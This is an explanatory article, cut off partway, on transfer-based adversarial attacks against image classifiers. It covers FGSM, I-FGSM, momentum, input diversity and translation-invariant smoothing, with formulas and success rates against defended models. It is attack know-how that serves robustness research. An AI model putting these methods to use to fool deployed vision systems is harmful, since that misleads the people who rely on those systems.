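# Translation-invariant and scale-invariant Nesterov attacks: how TI-FGSM and SI-NI-FGSM reduce overfitting to a surrogate model

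## Gradient attacks, surrogate models and how transfer is measured

An adversarial image is a picture with a small disturbance added to make an image classifier mislabel it. A person sees the same object in both the original and the altered picture, and often can't tell them apart. The attacker computes the disturbance from the classifier itself, which is why it can change the label when even much stronger random noise rarely does. An image computed on one classifier often misleads others too, though less reliably.

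TI-FGSM (the translation-invariant fast gradient sign method) and SI-NI-FGSM (the scale-invariant Nesterov iterative fast gradient sign method) are two ways of computing such images so that they also work on classifiers other than the one used to compute them. Both methods do this by reducing overfitting, in which the image fits the peculiarities of that one classifier too closely. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, and *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second. Researchers use both attacks to test how robust a classifier is.

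The surrogate model, also called the source or white-box model, is the classifier whose gradients the attacker uses. The target model is a different classifier on which the attacker tries the finished image, without access to its gradients. If the target also misclassifies the image, the image has transferred. Some other attacks that lack access to the target's internals send it many trial images and use its outputs to refine the attack. A transfer attack sends no trial images, which saves effort but gives the attacker no feedback before the real attempt.

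Researchers don't fully understand why adversarial images transfer between models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attribute it to different models learning similar decision boundaries around a given image. That would explain why transfer is common, and the remaining differences between the boundaries would explain why it is inconsistent.

### The loss, its gradient and the budget

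A classifier turns an image x into a probability for every category on its list. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly it does on the correct label y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss. An attack instead holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

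The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓJ, to find which changes will raise the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, so its gradient has 268,203 entries. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network.

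Without a limit the attacker could simply replace the picture, so every test sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. In symbols,

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x′ is the altered image and the L-infinity norm on the left is the largest single difference between the two images. The limit applies to each value separately. Changing one value by 16 and changing all 268,203 of them by 16 cost exactly the same under this rule. The usual budget is ε = 16 on the scale of 0 to 255 (some papers write 16/255), roughly 6% of the range, a size that early experimenters judged to look like slight noise at most.

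### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if the entry is zero. The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A perturbation η then changes the loss by the sum of each entry of η times the matching gradient entry. Each entry of η can be chosen independently, up to size ε, so each term of the sum is largest when the entry of η has size ε and the same sign as its gradient entry.

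FGSM therefore moves almost every pixel value up or down by the full step, regardless of the size of its gradient. The exceptions are values whose gradient is exactly zero and values so near 0 or 255 that a full step would leave the permitted range. If one value has a gradient of 0.001 and its neighbour a gradient of −0.000002, the loss is five hundred times more sensitive to the first, yet FGSM raises the first by 16 and lowers the second by the same amount. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes the method as assuming the same attack strength at every input dimension.

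Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. For a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the disturbance shifts the output by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the budget stays fixed, so many tiny changes in a large image add up to a big one. In logistic regression, a linear model for telling two classes apart, the FGSM disturbance is exactly the most damaging one the budget allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is not linear, so the straight-line approximation can be inaccurate over a step as long as 16.

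### I-FGSM: many small steps

The obvious repair is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this in what they called the basic iterative method, now usually I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. Later work mostly sets α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that T steps of this size cannot add up to more than ε, so the total change stays within the budget without the ε clipping. The related attack PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from a random point within the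 budget, so it does need that clipping.

With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel value changes by the full 16 allowed only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A value that goes up seven times and down three ends 6.4 above where it started. I-FGSM therefore produces a finer perturbation than FGSM, one that follows the curvature of the surrogate's loss. I-FGSM is far stronger than FGSM on the surrogate but often weaker on other models, because its perturbation fits the surrogate so closely. An attack overfits to the surrogate when further optimisation raises its success there while its success on target models stalls or falls.

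TI-FGSM and SI-NI-FGSM keep this framework's loss and perturbation budget, but change how the attacker computes the gradient or processes it before the sign step.

### The usual test

Most papers on transfer run nearly the same experiment. The attacker takes about 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, or from a compatible set that the organisers of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences used. One undefended network serves as the surrogate, and several others, some of them defended, serve as targets. The budget is 16 and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6. It is untargeted, so any wrong label counts. (A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder to transfer.)

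Dong and colleagues in 2019 used four undefended networks, including Inception v3, in turn as surrogates and tested the images on eight defended models. They also attacked all four surrogates at once, combining the networks' raw outputs before computing the loss. An image that misleads four models together is more likely to mislead a fifth, so results from an ensemble of surrogates are not directly comparable with results from a single one. Lin and colleagues followed the same pattern, but they report 16 iterations with a step size of 1.6. Their own algorithm sets the step size to ε/T, the perturbation budget divided by the number of iterations, so a step size of 1.6 with a budget of 16 implies 10 iterations.

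The experimental setup has changed little since. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred attacks, using the same budget, step size and number of steps for the untargeted ones. Their surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture. The undefended targets included three more convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

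### Defended models

A handful of defences recur in these tests:

- Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training data, some computed on the model in training and some on other models.
- A learned denoiser is a second network that removes the disturbance before classification. The best known, HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser), came first in the 2017 defence competition.
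- Random resizing and padding changes the picture's size and position by a random amount before classification, so that a finely tuned disturbance no longer lines up.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail, and with luck the disturbance goes too.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes the majority label, which gives a provable guarantee against sufficiently small changes.
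- Diffusion purification (DiffPure) adds noise to the picture and then has a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, rebuild a clean version.

Plain adversarial training, which uses only adversarial images computed on the model being trained, goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues. On handwritten digits, it cut one network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the images computed on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those computed on the adversarially trained one.

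In the standard test, the attacker computes adversarial images on undefended surrogates without using any knowledge of the defence, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety. Dong and colleagues noted in 2019 that new attacks with access to the model had already broken most defences without formal guarantees, including some that resisted transferred images well.

### What a success rate counts

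The success rate is the share of adversarial images that a model misclassifies. Wang and colleagues calculate it as the number of images for which f(x′) ≠ y, divided by the number of images produced, where f is the model under test. The denominator includes images that did not mislead the surrogate. Their scores for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps) show how the measure behaves.

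| Model under test | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, undefended convolutional network | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| ViT, undefended vision transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Learned denoiser (HGD) | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Diffusion purification | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Adversarial training | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% |

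The attacks score much higher against the adversarially trained model than against the undefended vision transformer, but this probably doesn't mean the adversarially trained model is easier to mislead. The three attacks score within a point of each other against it, although they differ greatly in strength elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the formula doesn't account for whether the model classified an image correctly before the attack. Adversarial training on ImageNet tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, and if this model already mislabels nearly 40% of the clean test images, any attack will score about 40%. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and the scores near 27% against randomised smoothing suggest the same explanation.

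A floor like this makes the differences between attacks look smaller. If the floor is 39.7% and the images the model already misclassified stay misclassified, MI-FGSM's score of 40.6% means that it fooled the model on about 1.5% of the images the model had classified correctly. The benchmark's strongest input-transformation attack scored 60.9% on the same model, which corresponds to about 35% of those images.

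The older defences misclassify far fewer clean images. According to *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a network hardened by ensemble adversarial training labelled 97.8% of clean test images correctly, and between 94.1% and 97.6% when the images were first JPEG-compressed, depending on the compression quality. Lin and colleagues kept the clean error rate low in their own tests by choosing images that nearly all of their test models classified correctly. Success rates against the defences of 2017 to 2019 can therefore be taken more or less at face value, but a score of 40% against a newer adversarially trained model may consist almost entirely of images the model would have misclassified without an attack.

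Papers differ in the denominator they use. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate as the fraction of images misleading the surrogate that also mislead the target. Excluding the other images hardly matters for a strong iterated attack, since almost every image misleads the surrogate, but it would remove half the images from the count for FGSM in the table above.

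Comparisons between papers are still less reliable, even when the defence has the same name. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* introduced NRP, a purifying network, and put it in front of a hardened classifier. MI-FGSM images from Inception v3 succeeded against this combination 4.5% of the time. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM images from ResNet-50 succeeded against NRP 58.5% of the time. The two tests used different surrogates, and the classifiers behind NRP may also have differed.

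An untargeted attack can also succeed by causing a minor error, such as Kurakin and colleagues' example of a model that mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* reports how often the correct label was still among the model's five best guesses after an attack. MI-FGSM images computed on a 152-layer ResNet misled Inception v3 61.1% of the time, but pushed the correct label out of the top five only 27.3% of the time.

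## 2014 to 2018: iterated attacks fit the surrogate too closely

Iterating an attack strengthens it on the surrogate but can make it transfer worse to other models. When Lin and colleagues used Inception v3 as the surrogate, replacing FGSM's single step with the small steps of I-FGSM raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 67.1% to 99.9%. The rate fell on all six other models, including Inception v4, a closely related network (from 26.7% to 20.7%), and ResNet-101 (from 24.4% to 15.3%). The average over all seven models hardly changed (24.0% against 23.8%), because the gain on the surrogate offset the losses on the others.

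The pattern still held in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where I-FGSM misled the ResNet-50 surrogate almost every time but did worse than FGSM on all seven undefended targets.

In their 2017 paper on momentum, Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps from one to ten, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. I-FGSM's success rate on three other networks gradually declined as the steps increased. FGSM, by contrast, underfits and fails to fool even the surrogate on many images.

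### How general the effect is

The effect is common but not universal. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran both attacks between six convolutional ImageNet networks (two ResNets, two VGGs and two DenseNets). The iterated attack transferred better than FGSM in 22 of the 30 pairings. In the other eight, the surrogate was a VGG and the target was a ResNet or DenseNet.

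Part of the disagreement may come from the step size. Wu and colleagues took five steps of 5 with a budget of 15, so a pixel value could reach its limit after three steps in the same direction. In the standard test, a pixel value needs all ten steps to reach its limit, so some of FGSM's advantage there may come from its larger perturbation. But the step size can't explain the whole disagreement, because the VGG surrogates showed the usual loss in transfer with the same five steps.

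Extra steps don't always reduce transfer, either. From VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, FGSM succeeded 19.1% of the time and the five-step attack 15.9%, but a hundred-step version with a step size of 1 reached 24.1%. (The last figure comes from a separate experiment, possibly on different images.) Overfitting therefore depends on the surrogate, the target and the step schedule, not just the number of steps.

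### The analogy with training

Dong and colleagues compared computing an adversarial image to training a model, and Lin and colleagues based their attacks on this comparison. In training, an optimiser adjusts a model's weights to fit a set of examples, and the model generalises if it also works on new ones. In an attack, the pixel values correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, the target models to the test data, and transfer to generalisation.

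The analogy suggests using a better optimiser or more training data, which here means more surrogates. Its best support is that extra optimisation stopped hurting transfer once the image had to fit three surrogates together. Dong and colleagues attacked three of four undefended networks together and tested the images on the fourth, leaving out each network in turn. I-FGSM beat FGSM every time, with success rates of 72.1% to 45.7% when Inception v3 was the target and 43.5% to 35.9% when ResNet-152 was. With a single surrogate, I-FGSM had lost to FGSM in 10 of the 12 pairings of the same networks.

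The comparison fails in several places. Using a single surrogate is like training on one example, and no one would expect a model trained that way to generalise. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, also draws different examples at each step. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) treats the iterated attack as a version of this method that draws the same model every time. Since there is no variation between draws to reduce, its attack uses the variation of the gradient around the image instead.

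Generalisation theory also usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. But surrogates and targets are a few networks that researchers picked, and a defended target may differ systematically from every surrogate. Adding more surrogates of the same kind would then be of limited use.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, also found that the data augmentations that produced the best-generalising surrogates gave the worst transfer, so a classifier that generalises well is not necessarily a good surrogate. They tested CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. At a budget of 16, images from a normally trained ResNet-18 misled a ResNet-50 92.8% of the time. With the heaviest CutMix training, the figure was 29.4%.

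### Gradients that change over short distances

Wu and colleagues proposed that the adversarial image overfits to noise in the surrogate's gradient. Two accurate classifiers should have losses with a similar overall shape, but each loss also has its own small bumps, which strongly affect the gradient. Following that gradient exactly would raise the surrogate's loss but might not raise the target's.

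To test this, they averaged the surrogate's gradient over m copies of the image with random noise added:

G(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x + ξᵢ, y)

Each ξᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which they set to 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. Across 5,000 images and two pairs of networks, the averaged gradient was more similar to the target's gradient than the raw one was, and the similarity increased with the number of copies.

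They also split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into the averaged gradient and a remainder perpendicular to it. For the image they plotted, a small change in either direction misled the ResNet-34. A small change along the averaged gradient also misled a DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not. This shows overfitting directly, though only for one image.

The variance-reduced attack uses G in place of the raw gradient at each step. Wu and colleagues compared it with I-FGSM, allowing each attack 100 gradient computations per image. The variance-reduced attack took five steps with 20 noisy copies each, while I-FGSM took 100 plain steps. The variance-reduced attack transferred better in all 20 pairings of five networks. Success rose from 50.1% to 80.6% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% from VGG-13 to ResNet-152. The noise had to be strong enough to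 smooth out the bumps without distorting the gradient. The best σ was about 15 for a ResNet-18 surrogate and 20 for a DenseNet-161.

The gains from removing local variation are strong evidence that it was harmful, but they don't show that it accounts for all of the overfitting. Even after averaging, VGG-13 remained a poor surrogate for ResNet-152.

### Gradient similarity and smoothness

Zhang and colleagues studied the surrogate instead of the attack. They trained surrogates in a dozen ways and measured the gradient similarity and smoothness of each. Gradient similarity is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's on unaltered images. Smoothness describes how little the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels.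 A small value means the loss curves gently.

They derived a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which has roughly the form

C − k · √(1 − S)

where S is the lowest gradient similarity over the data and C and k are positive. The bound rises with similarity, and a smoother surrogate raises it too. Since S is a worst case, the bound is probably loose in practice, and the measurements are more informative.

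On CIFAR-10, across four targets and three budgets, the correlation with transfer success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for similarity and from 0.42 to 0.77 for smoothness. Together the two properties accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer success. The attack's success rate on the surrogate had almost no correlation with transfer (−0.03 to 0.20), although this rate hardly varied, probably because most of the surrogates were so easy to fool.

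Smoothness mattered more at larger budgets. With ResNet-50 as the target, the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4 to 0.75 at a budget of 16, while the correlation between similarity and success fell from 0.91 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues argue that agreement between the surrogate's and target's gradients at the original image only helps over a longer distance if the surrogate's gradient keeps its direction.

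Adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate when the budget is small but a worse one when it is large. Zhang and colleagues found that, as the budget grows, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling.

Smoothness may also explain why attacks between the same two networks can transfer better in one direction than the other. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the iterated attack succeeded 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 but only 15.9% of the time in the other direction. Gradient similarity cannot explain this gap, because the cosine similarity of two gradients is the same whichever network is the surrogate. But the two networks can differ in smoothness, and also in how well they resist attacks as targets.

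The study compared surrogates trained in different ways and did not compare one attack step with ten, so it is only indirect evidence about the failure of I-FGSM. It does show how much the surrogate's training affects transfer. At a budget of 4, a plain iterated attack on a normally trained ResNet-18 misled ResNet-50 54.3% of the time, and adding momentum raised this to 58.4% in a separate run. The plain attack misled ResNet-50 83.1% of the time when the surrogate's training had penalised both sharp curvature in its weights and sensitivity to its input.

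### Different regions of the picture

In 2019, Dong, Pang and colleagues offered another explanation for defended models. They argued that defended models base their predictions on different regions of the image than undefended models do. If the surrogate identifies a dog mainly by its muzzle and the target by its ears and legs, changes concentrated on the muzzle will have little effect on the target's prediction.

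This explanation, which is the reasoning behind TI-FGSM, is compatible with the others, since two networks that depend on different regions will also have dissimilar gradients. But it calls for a different remedy, because adding noise to the picture doesn't move the muzzle, so the averaged gradient would still be concentrated there. None of the measurements by Wu or Zhang and their colleagues separates this cause from other sources of dissimilarity.

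### When averaging helps

Most of the remedies average gradients. Suppose that each entry of the surrogate's gradient is the sum of a shared part, which the target's gradient also contains, and a specific part, which only the surrogate's has. Suppose also that an attack averages the gradients from four altered copies of an image. The table tracks three pixel values.

| Pixel value | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Average |
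|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shared part +1; specific part −3, +2, −2, +3 | −2 | +3 | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| B: shared part +1; specific part always −3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| C: shared part +2, −2, +2, −2; no specific part | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

For value A, a single copy gives the wrong sign half the time, but the average gives the right sign. For value B, the specific part is the same in every copy, so averaging can't remove it and the attack moves the pixel the wrong way. For value C, the alterations have changed the shared part, so averaging destroys the useful signal. Averaging works when the alterations change the specific part a lot and the shared part very little.

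In practice the specific parts will be partly alike. If they have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ between copies, the variance that remains after averaging m copies is

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

The first term doesn't shrink however many copies the attack uses.

Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, both normally trained on CIFAR-10. Two gradients would have about this similarity if each were the sum of a shared part and a model-specific part 2.5 times as long, with all three parts at right angles to one another.

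Suppose the shared part of every entry has size 1 and the specific part is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5. A single gradient has the same sign as the shared part in about 66% of entries. Averaging 20 copies with independent specific parts raises this to 96%. If the specific parts have a correlation of 0.5, 20 copies give only 71%, and adding more makes almost no difference. An attack therefore gains more from averaging copies with less correlated specific parts than from adding more copies.

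### MI-FGSM: adding up the gradients

MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages over the steps of the attack itself. Ordinary I-FGSM discards each gradient after using it. MI-FGSM keeps a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dong and colleagues had noticed that the gradient's size varies considerably from step to step, so they divide by this norm to make the size the same at each step. With μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM. With μ = 1, g is the sum of the normalised gradients so far, so it has the same sign as their average.

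Suppose one pixel value has normalised gradients of +3, −1, +2, −1 and −1 over five steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the value up twice and down three times. With steps of 1.6, the value ends 1.6 below where it started. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the running total, which is +3, +2, +4, +3 and +2. The total is always positive, so the value ends 8 above where it started, five times as far as with I-FGSM and in the opposite direction.

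In the original test, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, MI-FGSM matched I-FGSM's 100% success rate on the surrogate. It raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% and on ResNet-152 from 16.2% to 35.6%. It roughly doubled the rates against three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, but the highest was only 15.2%. The best decay factor was about 1. Transfer no longer declined as the number of steps grew to ten.

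Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that the surrogate has small regions around an image where it classifies differently from other models. I-FGSM gets stuck in these poor local maxima, while a steadier direction carries the attack past them. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, from 2025, still credits the steadier direction. As evidence, Dong and colleagues showed that successive perturbations have a higher cosine similarity in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. But momentum is a running total of gradients, which makes successive directions similar by construction. The result therefore confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but doesn't show that steadiness is why the images transfer.

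They also suggested a simpler reason, which is that a steady direction makes the overall perturbation larger, as in the example above. The original experiments don't separate the two effects.

The ten gradients that momentum combines come from nearby points on one path and from one network, so the parts specific to the surrogate are likely to be correlated. This may be why averaging over noisy copies of the image still helps considerably. For attacks transferred from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, Wu and colleagues measured success rates of 65.6% with momentum, 73.1% with noisy copies and 86.5% with both. All three versions took five steps, but those with noisy copies computed 20 times as many gradients.

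### DIM: changing the input at every step

Training often uses data augmentation, which shows the model altered versions of each picture so that it can't fit incidental details. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied the same idea to the attack. Their method, DIM, does the following at each step:

1. With probability p, usually 0.5, it resizes the current image from 299 pixels across to a random size between 299 and 329.
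2. It pads the resized image with zeros at random positions to make it 330 pixels across.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss on the altered image, carries it back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels, and takes the usual sign step.

DIM uses only one random version of the image per step, so it doesn't average gradients within a step. Adding momentum averages them across steps, because the running total combines gradients from differently sized and positioned images. Xie and colleagues tested the combination on 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 15 and a step size of 1. The table shows some of their results with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

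| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Hardened Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| DIM without momentum | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| DIM with momentum | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

On Inception v4, DIM and momentum each add a little over 20 percentage points to I-FGSM's success rate, and together they add 49. This suggests that they remove different errors, or at least that neither removes all the errors the other could.

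The same random resizing also helps without the sign step. Xie and colleagues added it to the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation rather than changing the image up to a fixed limit. Examples made on Inception v3 then fooled Inception v4 16.8% of the time, up from 5.7%.

When the attack had to fit six surrogate networks at once, with Inception v3 held out as the target, adding DIM to momentum raised success on the target from 71.4% to 80.7% but lowered it on the surrogates from 96.9% to 90.1%. Increasing the transformation probability p raised the target rate and lowered the surrogate rate further, as we would expect from a method that reduces overfitting.

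Xie and colleagues suggested that different networks have similar decision boundaries because they learned from the same pictures, and that an adversarial image that still fools a network after small transformations lies in a larger region of error that the networks share. They did not test this hypothesis. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but the adversarial images made with resizing and padding transferred best.

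### Why the leading defences of 2017 held out

MI-FGSM won both attack contests in the 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The untargeted entry attacked eight networks together, four of them adversarially trained. Xie and colleagues later rebuilt the three best defences and attacked them using the same eight networks as surrogates, choosing a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random for each batch of images.

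| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM without momentum | DIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place: learned denoiser (HGD) | 14.0% | 14.9% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Second place: random resizing and padding | 35.6% | 45.7% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Third place: JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming | 30.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 64.4% |

Xie and colleagues' main result for DIM with momentum is an average success rate of 73.0%, but three of the six models in that average were also used as surrogates. Against the three defences in the table, DIM with momentum averages 51.4%, compared with 35.7% for MI-FGSM.

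These results fit the averaging explanation. DIM adds the most to MI-FGSM, 24 points, against random resizing and padding, the same operation DIM applies during the attack. It adds 18 points against the third defence, whose zooming and shifting are related operations, and only 5 against the denoiser.

None of the eight surrogates had a denoiser in front of it, so the gradients contained no information about which changes a denoiser would remove. A pattern that misleads all eight networks but doesn't survive denoising is the same in every gradient, like pixel value B in the earlier table, so neither momentum nor resizing can average it away. JPEG compression causes the same problem because it discards fine detail that every surrogate still receives. This explanation is an inference from the scores, and Xie and colleagues did not test it separately.

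The small budgets also helped the defences. Lin and colleagues attacked the same three defences with MI-FGSM at the full budget of 16, using four undefended surrogates. They succeeded 36.9% of the time against the denoiser, more than twice the rate in Xie and colleagues' test, and 40.8% of the time against the third defence. They succeeded only 29.3% of the time against random resizing and padding, despite the larger budget, probably because none of their surrogates was adversarially trained. MI-FGSM succeeded on fewer than half the images against each defence in both tests.

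## 2019: smoothing the gradient with a kernel (TI-FGSM)

Attacks that used momentum and random resizing on a single undefended surrogate still rarely fooled the leading defences of 2017. When Dong and colleagues ran DIM on Inception v3 in 2019, the images fooled the competition's winning denoiser only 9.7% of the time. The rate rose to 38.3% when they also smoothed the gradient with a convolution before the sign step. This operation is called translation-invariant smoothing, or TI. Adding TI to the one-step attack gives TI-FGSM, and adding it to DIM gives TI-DIM.

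### The diagnosis: defended models use other parts of the picture

Dong and colleagues based the method on their view that defended and undefended models rely on different regions of the image. Their evidence came from class activation mapping, which produces heat maps showing which parts of an image contribute most to a network's prediction. The maps of three undefended networks (Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) looked alike, but those of four defences looked different. One defence was a network hardened by ensemble adversarial training, and the other three clean or transform the image before classifying it.

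They suggested two causes for the difference: adversarial training changes the data a network learns from, and the other defences change the picture before it reaches the network. They also cited earlier work in which the gradients of defended models matched human perception well and those of ordinary models looked like noise. The heat maps make the diagnosis plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much the maps differ or test whether the defences with the most unusual maps resist transferred images best.

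The sign step also complicates the argument because it changes almost every pixel value by the same amount, even in regions the surrogate hardly uses. In those regions the surrogate's gradient entries are small, and their signs may be mostly noise. A defended model that relies on those regions would then receive a full-strength perturbation with little useful pattern. This explanation is an inference from how the sign step works, and it gives a reason to reduce the noise in the signs.

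### The objective: a weighted sum over shifted copies

An ordinary attack raises the loss on one image. Dong and colleagues proposed raising it on many shifted copies of the image at once:

maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j pixels along the other. Both i and j range from −k to k, giving (2k + 1)² copies, including the unshifted one. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how much each copy counts. An image that raises the loss on all the copies should depend less on how its perturbation lines up with the surrogate's features.

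Earlier researchers had optimised adversarial images over rotations, shifts and added noise so that the images would still work in the physical world. They sampled transformations and computed a gradient for each one.

With k = 7, the new objective has 225 shifted copies of the image, so a ten-step attack would need 2,250 backward passes instead of ten. Dong and colleagues chose shifts over other transformations because shifts allow a shortcut that needs only one gradient per step.

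### From 225 gradients to one

Let D(x) stand for the gradient of the loss at picture x, with the label held fixed. The derivation has four steps.

1. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The attack therefore needs Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∇ₓJ(Tᵢⱼ(x), y).
2. A shift only moves pixel values to new places. Changing an original pixel has the same effect as changing the shifted picture at the place where that pixel landed. By the chain rule, ∇ₓJ(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) = T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(D(Tᵢⱼ(x))). In words, the attacker computes the gradient at the shifted picture and then shifts that gradient back.
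3. The gradient at the shifted picture is assumed to be nearly the same as the gradient at the original: D(Tᵢⱼ(x)) ≈ D(x).
4. The sum is now Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(D(x)), which combines shifted copies of a single gradient. This is the convolution W ∗ D(x), where W is a grid of (2k + 1) × (2k + 1) numbers, called the kernel, with Wᵢⱼ = w₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ.

Step 3 introduces the approximation. The other steps are exact except near the border, where a shift pushes some pixels out of the frame. The convolution replaces each gradient entry with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which takes very little computation compared with a backward pass.

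### Similar losses do not imply similar gradients

Dong and colleagues justified step 3 by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, their ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. They acknowledged that real networks have this property only approximately. To check it, they shifted the 1,000 test images by up to 10 pixels in each direction, fed them to the four undefended networks and averaged the loss at each shift. The average loss varied smoothly, and they concluded that a network treats a slightly shifted picture as almost the same input.

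This check measures the loss, but step 3 is about the gradient, and a function whose values are nearly constant can still have a slope that varies widely. For example, 0.2 + 0.01 · sin(1000x) always lies between 0.19 and 0.21, but its slope swings between −10 and +10. Averaging over 1,000 images also hides how much the loss changes for any one of them.

There is a deeper problem with the justification, which follows directly from the equations. Suppose a network were exactly translation-invariant, so that J(T(x), y) = J(x, y) for every picture and every small shift T. Differentiating both sides gives

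D(T(x)) = T(D(x))

so the gradient moves with the picture. Step 3 assumes that it stays where it was.

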